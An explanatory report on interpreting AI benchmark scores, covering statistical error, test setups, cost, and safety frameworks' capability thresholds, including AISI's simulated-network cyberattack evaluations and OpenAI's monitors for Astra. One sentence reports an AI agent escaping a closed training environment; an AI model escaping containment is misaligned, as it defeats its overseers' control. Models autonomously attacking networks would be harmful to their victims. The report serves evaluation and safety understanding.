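OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes a person about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI has since reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for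 GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost over $600. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

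In the same season, AI matched professionals nearly half the time on one benchmark and almost never on another. Both results can be right because the benchmarks differ in at least three ways.

Length is the simplest. A 29-hour project is about as long as four GDPval tasks. If an agent had a 47.6% chance of doing each of four parts well enough, and one bad part spoiled the project, it would succeed 5% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the parts of a real project aren't independent and winning a comparison isn't the same as doing a job well enough. But it shows that the compounding of failures alone could turn a respectable score into a very low one.

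The two benchmarks also test different kinds of work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which language models produce readily. Much of the Remote Labor Index is design, sound, video and 3D modelling, where an agent has to operate specialised software and check the result by eye or ear. Many of the failures there were basic, such as damaged files or missing parts.

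Finally, GDPval's tasks come with the instructions and reference files a model needs. The professionals who wrote them had already decided what the problem was, as the author of an exam question does. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's researchers gave it shorter prompts with less context. An 83% score on GDPval is therefore strong evidence that a model can produce good work once someone has specified the task properly, but weaker evidence that it could take over that person's job. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index are also limited evidence, because they are for agents from autumn 2025 and because a mostly finished animation that a freelancer could fix in an hour counts the same as a blank file.

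Neither benchmark includes much back-and-forth with a client or colleagues, which was where the Oxford participants ran into trouble.

### What exams are still good for

Professional exams have advantages that most AI benchmarks lack. Every candidate faces the same questions under the same marking rules. Test makers try out new questions on real candidates first, then drop or revise the ones that don't work. Wang and colleagues note that this review can take several months or even a year.

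Exam-style scores also agree with one another. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. Among the 17 that test capabilities, two benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same ability. Similarly, on the Arabic test, models that did well on questions labelled easy also tended to do well on those labelled hard, even though the labels were a poor guide to which questions the models would miss.

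This helps someone who wants to know which of two models is generally stronger, because an exam score gives some indication of how a model would do on tests it hasn't taken. It is less useful for judging one particular ability, because a benchmark labelled "reasoning" may reveal little that a benchmark labelled "knowledge" wouldn't. For example, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. A developer who reports a high score on BBQ may therefore mostly be reporting that its model reasons well.

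The agreement is also partly due to the range of models Desai and colleagues included, from half a billion parameters to hundreds of billions. Almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest, which raises every correlation. Among a few models of similar strength, rankings can disagree, as they did for GPT-6 Luna and GLM 5.3 Flash.

An exam is therefore most useful as an early filter. It made sense to start testing GPT-4 on contracts after it passed the bar exam, but not GPT-3.5, which failed.

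### When failure is mistaken for inability

People can also conclude too much from a failed test. In *Caveat Lector*, Mik (2024) argued that producing text is only a small part of legal work, which is a fair objection to reading much into a bar exam pass. She also gave lawyers the sound advice to verify every sentence a model writes. But she also argued that language models "will remain unable" to perform complex reasoning tasks because they don't understand words. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it can plainly do the reasoning those problems require, though whether it understands them is open to debate.

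Academic publishing makes this mistake easy because models change faster than journals can print results. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. Where possible, they compared each tested model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index with that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. About 13 points separate the original GPT-4 from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap does not include the further delay between testing and publication.

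The figure of 10.45 is probably too high. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of the others. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about which model they choose, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between 3.52 and 10.45 points.

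Researchers can reasonably study an old or cheap model as long as they limit their conclusions to that model, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on, a setting that can change the result completely. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may have no way to tell that the researchers tested a small model from two years earlier with its reasoning off.

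Gringras and Salahshoor add that a paper about an old model may still be right about new ones. They didn't rerun any of the tests. Hx2Dx shows a weakness that did last, at least in part.

Even a test of a current product can make it look worse than it is. A much-reported study in early 2026 found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, failed to send 51.6% of emergencies to an emergency department. The figure came from four cases, each in 16 versions. The researchers required the service to answer with a single letter, told it to use only the information in the message and barred it from asking questions.

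Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of that study's 60 cases to six other models. In the original format, the models underestimated the urgency of the four emergencies 17% of the time. When patients' messages sounded natural and the models could reply in their own words, the rate rose to 50%, the opposite of what the asthma experiment would suggest. But every reply graded as an underestimate in that natural format recommended care the same day. The scale had no letter for same-day care, so the graders counted it as "within 24–48 hours". Many of these replies also told the patient what to check and when to go straight to hospital.

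Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results show that, with the same models and patients, half of the emergencies could count as failures in one format and a sixth in another. The results don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the study didn't test it and same-day care may still be too slow for a severe asthma attack.

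## How to read the size of a gap between two scores

As the tests on medical emergencies showed, a gap between two scores doesn't always reflect a difference between the models. It may come from luck or from different test setups. It may also look large in one unit and small in another, and models with similar totals may have very different strengths. Luck is worth checking first, because many published gaps could be due to luck alone.

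### Could the gap be luck?

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from this idea. Another sample from the same pool would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates how different. If each answer is simply right or wrong, it is

√(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. A model that gets 90% of them right has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or about 2.1 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error √2 times as large, about 3 points. By the usual test of 1.96 standard errors, the two scores have to be about 6 points apart before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Scores of 87% and 93%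 just pass. If a company announces that its new model beats a rival by two points on this benchmark, readers have learned very little about which one is better. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

Counting how many benchmarks a model wins can mislead, because some of the wins may be luck. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show this. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has 2,500 school mathematics questions. Dreadnought wins two of the three benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is too large to attribute to luck.

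MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. The simple formula treats all 2,500 questions as independent, so a gap of 2.7 points would look significant when it may not be. Miller therefore treats related questions as a cluster, which raises the standard error when a model tends to get them right or wrong together. In results from Anthropic's models, the clustered error was 1.9 times the simple one on MGSM and three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

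Some of the luck comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Testers can reduce this by asking each question several times and averaging the marks. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions. Asking each question four times instead of once lowers the standard error by about 30%. No number of repeats can lower it by more than about 42%, because the rest of the error comes from the choice of questions. A tester who counted four answers to each of 198 questions as 792 separate questions would overstate the precision of the score.

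### Comparing answers question by question

Two models usually answer the same questions, and many of those questions are easy or hard for both. Suppose model A gets 186 of 198 right and model B gets 178. The gap is 4 points, or about 1.5 standard errors by the method above, so it could well be due to chance.

Suppose the tester looks at individual questions and finds that the models had the same result on all but ten. A alone was right on nine of those, and B alone on one. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and ten tosses split at least that unevenly only about one time in fifty, so A is probably better. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the same totals would have come with about 30 disagreements, split roughly 19 to 11. Thirty tosses split at least that unevenly about one time in five. Because the totals are the same in both cases, the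 tester needs the question-by-question results to tell which case applies.

Miller's general formula for the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their marks across questions. If r is 0.5 and each standard error is 2.1 points, the gap needed falls from about 6 points to 4.2. Miller calls this a "free" improvement, since it takes no extra questions, and urges developers to publish the paired figures. Outsiders can't calculate them from two totals.

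These formulas are less reliable on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that below a few hundred questions the usual method can badly understate the uncertainty. In the extreme case, a model gets 30 out of 30 and its standard error comes out as zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 90% would get a perfect score about 4% of the time. With 198 questions and a score near 90%, the problem is small. The usual method puts model B's true rate between 85.7% and 94.1%, while the Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 0% and 100%, gives 84.9% to 93.4%.

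Error bars based only on the questions also leave out noise from other sources. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware, the environments agents work in, and the grading procedure, which may itself rely on a language model.

### Points, errors and log-odds

A gap that is unlikely to be due to chance can still look large or small depending on the unit used to express it. Every row below has a gap of one percentage point. The last column gives the number of questions each model would have to answer, with a separate sample for each model, for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

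| Scores | Reduction in errors | Gap in log-odds | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 2% | 0.04 | 19,200 |
| 90% and 91% | 10% | 0.12 | 6,600 |
| 98% and 99% | 50% | 0.70 | 1,130 |

The best unit depends on the decision. Percentage points are fine for counting finished work, since a model given 10,000 documents will get 100 more of them right in any of these rows. The relative fall in errors matters to a manager who employs people to correct the mistakes. A move from 98% to 99% halves the number of people needed, but a move from 50% to 51% reduces it by only about 2%. The relative fall also matters for long tasks, where small error rates compound. Log-odds are more useful for comparing gaps on benchmarks of different difficulty.

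### Turning a gap into months

News reports often describe one model as some number of months behind another. Epoch AI estimated this lag for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It used its capabilities index to compare the best of them with the best models overall from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and the average lag was four months.

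Epoch measured the lag by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and looking back for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it drew random samples of its benchmark scores, refitted the index to each sample and counted how often the open model scored higher. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treated it as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew from four months to six.

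The 5% rule favors the follower and, oddly, noisier scores tend to produce a shorter lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. Under the outright rule, Kimi was therefore at least five months behind at release. Under the 5% rule, it might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, since both scores are uncertain by several points.

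A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch compares its 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The index rose by about 1.1 points a month from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, then by about 2.2 points a month to Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The comparison is rough because Epoch changed how it fits the index in between. Eight points is about seven months of progress at the slower pace and less than four at the faster one.

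A four-month lag also doesn't mean that the follower will catch up in four months, because the leaders will have improved by then. Epoch thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

The size of a gap also depends on which models are counted as followers. Epoch AI had earlier found that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. When it compared Chinese models with American ones over nearly the same period, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. These figures measure different gaps, but they are easy to confuse because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. They may differ partly because Meta's open models, which are American,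 count as followers in the first comparison but are grouped with the other US models in the second.

### One benchmark, two setups

Differences in test setup can change scores far more than luck would. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score for a frontier model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with unstated rules, was 0.51% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

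The score compares the number of actions a model uses on each level of the games with a human baseline, the median for people who completed that level. To get 100%, a model must match or beat that baseline on every level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 70.3% in the standard setup.

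| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the company's models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup, but the figures there for Astra and Gemini are the adapted ones. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz gives Fable's standard score as 79%, which would still put it ahead of Astra.

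Fable leads by about 11 points in the standard setup, and Astra leads by about two in the adapted one. Both setups use the same games, but in the standard one a model carries forward only its own notes, not its earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found that the official software at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol needed a sixth as many output tokens.

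A standard score therefore depends partly on how well a model takes notes. Fable seems to lose less than Astra when it has only its notes, and Gemini loses the most. In the adapted setup, all three models score too close to the maximum to rank confidently. ARC Prize found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored from 96.7% to 99.9% in that setup depending on how much it reasoned, a range wider than Astra's current lead over Fable.

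The standard figure is more useful to someone who plans to run several companies' models with the same software, or who wants to know how a model performs without its maker's tools. The adapted figure better indicates what customers will get from OpenAI's own products, since the company uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% makes no sense for either purpose, because only Astra was tested with adapted settings.

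A shared setup may also suit some models better than others. OpenAI objected to the standard setup in July, and The Decoder reported that the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked some newer features.

Some testers build software specially for the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. They report 95% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13% in the official setup, and 99% with two Claude models. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Still, the software clearly made a large difference, so the score reflects both the model and the software.

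Help of this kind may not carry over to new tasks. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using handmade software, scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one.

### Reasoning effort and cost

Developers usually let customers choose how much a model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort in both setups and published the cost of each full run.

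| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Cost | Adapted score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 range from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the setup and the reasoning effort, and someone could truthfully report any of them as its result. In the standard setup, changing only the effort moves the score by as much as 45 points, four times Fable's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra. The model also scored higher in that setup with no reasoning than with a little. In the adapted setup, each increase in effort made the run cheaper, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves.

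ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, so that readers can see what a higher score costs. For paid work, the cost of each success is often more useful. If a user checks every attempt and tries again after a failure, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost of a finished task is

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

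Suppose one model costs $3 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while another costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. If checking is free, a finished task costs $3.33 with the first model and $1.67 with the second. If each check takes $5 of someone's time, a finished task costs $8.89 with the first and $10 with the second. The more reliable model is cheaper when a check costs more than $3.

### Similar totals, different strengths

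Two models can get the same score, in the same setup and at the same cost, and still be good at different things. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined 1,348 models from a public leaderboard of open models, all of which had answered the same 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A variant of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model got 3,253 right, and a much larger DeepSeek model got 3,239.

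| Questions | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,761 | 56.5% | 56.2% |
| Order of adjectives | 92.0% | 56.0% |
| Counting objects | 39.2% | 61.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.6% | 55.6% |

The totals differ by only 14 answers, but on 2,158 questions exactly one model was right. That is about three-quarters of the 2,830 or so we would expect if the models' mistakes were unrelated, so they overlapped surprisingly little. A paired comparison would correctly find no significant difference between the totals, but someone who stopped there might choose the wrong model for counting objects.

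Some gaps between scores don't reflect a difference in skill. On one task with yes-or-no answers, the model BgGPT got all 122 questions right when the answer was "yes" and none of the 128 when it was "no". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. A model that always answered "yes" and one that always answered "no" would get the same scores, 49% and 51%, which on their own look like the results of two mediocre reasoners.

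Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score depended on which answer was correct. Removing that part of the score moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. But the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate test of 17 models, a similar adjustment reduced the ranking's agreement with one based on the full text of the answers, from a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.88. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of these models and may be less prone to favour one answer.

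The Claude and Gemini results on GeoBench, the test that involves images, showed that newer models are also better at some tasks than others. A buyer who needs a model for images could reasonably give those results more weight than a difference of a point or two on Epoch's overall index.

A user can compare two models more systematically by weighting each score by that task's share of the work. If half of the work were counting objects and half were recognising shapes, Phi would score about 30% and DeepSeek about 58%. If all of it were ordering adjectives, Phi would score 36 points higher than DeepSeek.

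A single scale loses little information when one model is better at everything the user needs, because that model ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. One model is very likely better across the board when comparing the original GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are about 48 points apart on Epoch's index, but this is much less likely for two models two points apart.

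## Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards

Misreading test results may leave a buyer with the slightly worse of two models, but the stakes are higher when a developer uses those results to decide whether a model needs protection against misuse. Several developers have published safety frameworks in which they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and state what they will do when a model reaches one.

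### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve the same purpose. OpenAI's framework sets a High threshold for cybersecurity and a Critical threshold above it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

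Both descriptions concern what a model could do in the world, and neither mentions a score. They leave room for judgement about how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI can't test these abilities on real power stations, so it relies on benchmarks and simulated networks as stand-ins, along with expert opinion.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

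A stand-in test can be much better at showing that a model is harmless than at showing that it is dangerous. If the test is far easier than the harmful task it stands in for, a model that fails the test almost certainly can't do the task, but a model that passes may or may not be able to.

The table applies Bayes' rule to invented numbers, as we did for the bar exam. Before the test, we assume a 20% chance that the model has the dangerous capability.

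| Test | Pass rate if dangerous | Pass rate if not | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, run well | 98% | 40% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Easy, run badly | 70% | 30% | 10% | 37% |
| Saturated | 98% | 98% | 20% | 20% |
| Very hard | 50% | 1% | 11% | 93% |

A model's failure on the easy test is reassuring only if the testers ran it well. An outside group that has a few days with a model, and can't switch off its refusals, may miss an ability that users with more time will discover. Nearly every model passes a saturated test, so the result adds no useful information. Comparing transcripts can recover some information from such tests, but the method failed when a new kind of model appeared. Passing a very hard test is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing one proves little.

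How much doubt a developer should accept depends on how the burden of safeguards compares with the harm they would prevent in a dangerous model. If the burden is a fiftieth of the harm, safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. In the table, the chance falls below 2% only when a model fails the well-run easy test, so a model that failed the badly run test would still need safeguards.

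### Acting without a clear answer

In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only High. Testing of Astra was still going on, and OpenAI didn't say that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, but it began treating Astra as though it might have.

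OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's trained parameters. It also set up monitors to check the model's reasoning for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

Requiring safeguards unless tests have ruled out danger gives developers a reason to test well. Weak tests rarely prove anything, so a company that relies on them has to pay for safeguards under this rule, but could avoid that expense if safeguards were required only after tests had proved danger. Safeguards also take time to build, and a company that waits for proof may get it after outsiders have started using the model or stolen it.

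Safeguards that block attackers can also hinder people who defend computer networks, because both groups need many of the same skills. OpenAI wants models with these skills to help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Pausing development can also let competitors get ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

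Once models saturate a test, the developer can't use it to rule out a dangerous capability in any later model. The threshold then no longer distinguishes a model that may be slightly dangerous from one that is extremely dangerous. Applying safeguards after an inconclusive test makes sense when the possible harm is much larger than the burden of the safeguards, but the developer still needs a harder test.

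Some capabilities have no obvious pass-or-fail test. Anthropic, for example, wants to know whether AI is speeding up the company's research. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview introduced a capability index that applies Epoch AI's method to internal and public benchmarks. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above it, which is within the normal error. A single model above the line could mean that AI sped up the research or that people made an unusually large advance by themselves.

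Outside experts with far more access didn't find a clear answer either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as having "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check the reasoning as they could check a benchmark score, and have to rely on METR's judgement.

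### A simulated network with no planted way in

In cybersecurity, testers could still build harder tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated company networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack unaided. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack in one of these simulations, The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

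AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's earlier networks had a weak path for models to find, but the designers knew of none in Zero Energy, which also followed many practices that security experts recommend. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the main results, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

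| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs clearly distinguish it from GPT-5.6 Sol, though they don't prove that it never fails. They also reached the new test's maximum score the first time AISI used it. The success rate can't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still do. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

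The task was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

Switching off safeguards is the right choice for measuring capability, since an attacker might bypass them or steal the model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. The absence of defenders is a more serious limitation, because an intruder who spends 15 hours inside a real network may set off alarms. The setup error somewhat inflates the result.

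AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results closely fit the second part of OpenAI's definition because the target was well protected, nobody had planted a route into it, and the models worked without human help. The models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

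Zero Energy is much weaker evidence for the first part of the definition, which concerns unknown flaws in many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to testing that part, because its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

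GPT-6 Astra did clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved anything at the top level. That gives some reason to doubt that Astra could attack many of the best-protected real systems, and it means the test can still measure further progress. The difficulty labels don't reliably show how hard the tasks are for the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the lower three levels.

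AISI's result came almost four months after OpenAI's warning in August and supports the decision to act early. If OpenAI had waited for evidence this clear, it would have kept working on Astra for those months under weaker controls. But one case can't show how often such caution will be justified.

OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November despite the Critical rating. With a model that capable, public safety depends largely on how well its safeguards work, and a test with the safeguards switched off can't measure that.

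### Perplexity as a general yardstick

Tests like Zero Energy cover only the dangers that someone has thought to test for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should use a more general measure, perplexity, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens, it is

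perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing coin tosses. Lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average loss per token, and developers usually report that figure. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

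Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that other methods mainly put it to use. If so, better prediction should bring new abilities, even if nobody can say which. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 and says that developers may not be testing for them today. If the logarithm is natural, a model at that level gives the correct token a (geometric) mean probability of about 50%. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

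Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, and said these could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. As Constantin notes, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if a company broke it.

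Perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It may also be better than a limit on computing power, because developers keep getting more out of the same computation. A METR employee, speaking personally, made that argument in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

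OpenAI's figures suggest that pretraining is improving quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on private code kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. At the faster rate, OpenAI's models would cross Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, in under seven weeks, leaving little time to agree on what to do. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the change of pace may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

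### What perplexity leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below are Kaplan's examples as given in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column shows Anthropic's capability index.

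| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

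Don't Worry About the Vase finds an even longer period of little change in loss in OpenAI's data, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If safeguards had been set in 2023 to trigger at a loss just below GPT-4's, nearly every model OpenAI built until the end of 2025 might have avoided them, including its first reasoning models. A high loss therefore can't rule out a dangerous capability, though ruling one out is the main reason to use an easy test in a safety threshold.

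In the draft paper *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) raised a similar problem with laws that assume models improve mainly through larger-scale pretraining. Caputo noted that companies were turning to reasoning models and cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", though that looks much less likely after OpenAI's results in 2026.

Kaplan also objects that developers could change the number without changing the model's ability much. Even if nobody cheats, comparing different companies' models is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens has a loss per token of 0.92, while one that divides it into 1,700 has a loss per token of 0.71, which is close to Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim points out that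 Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are.

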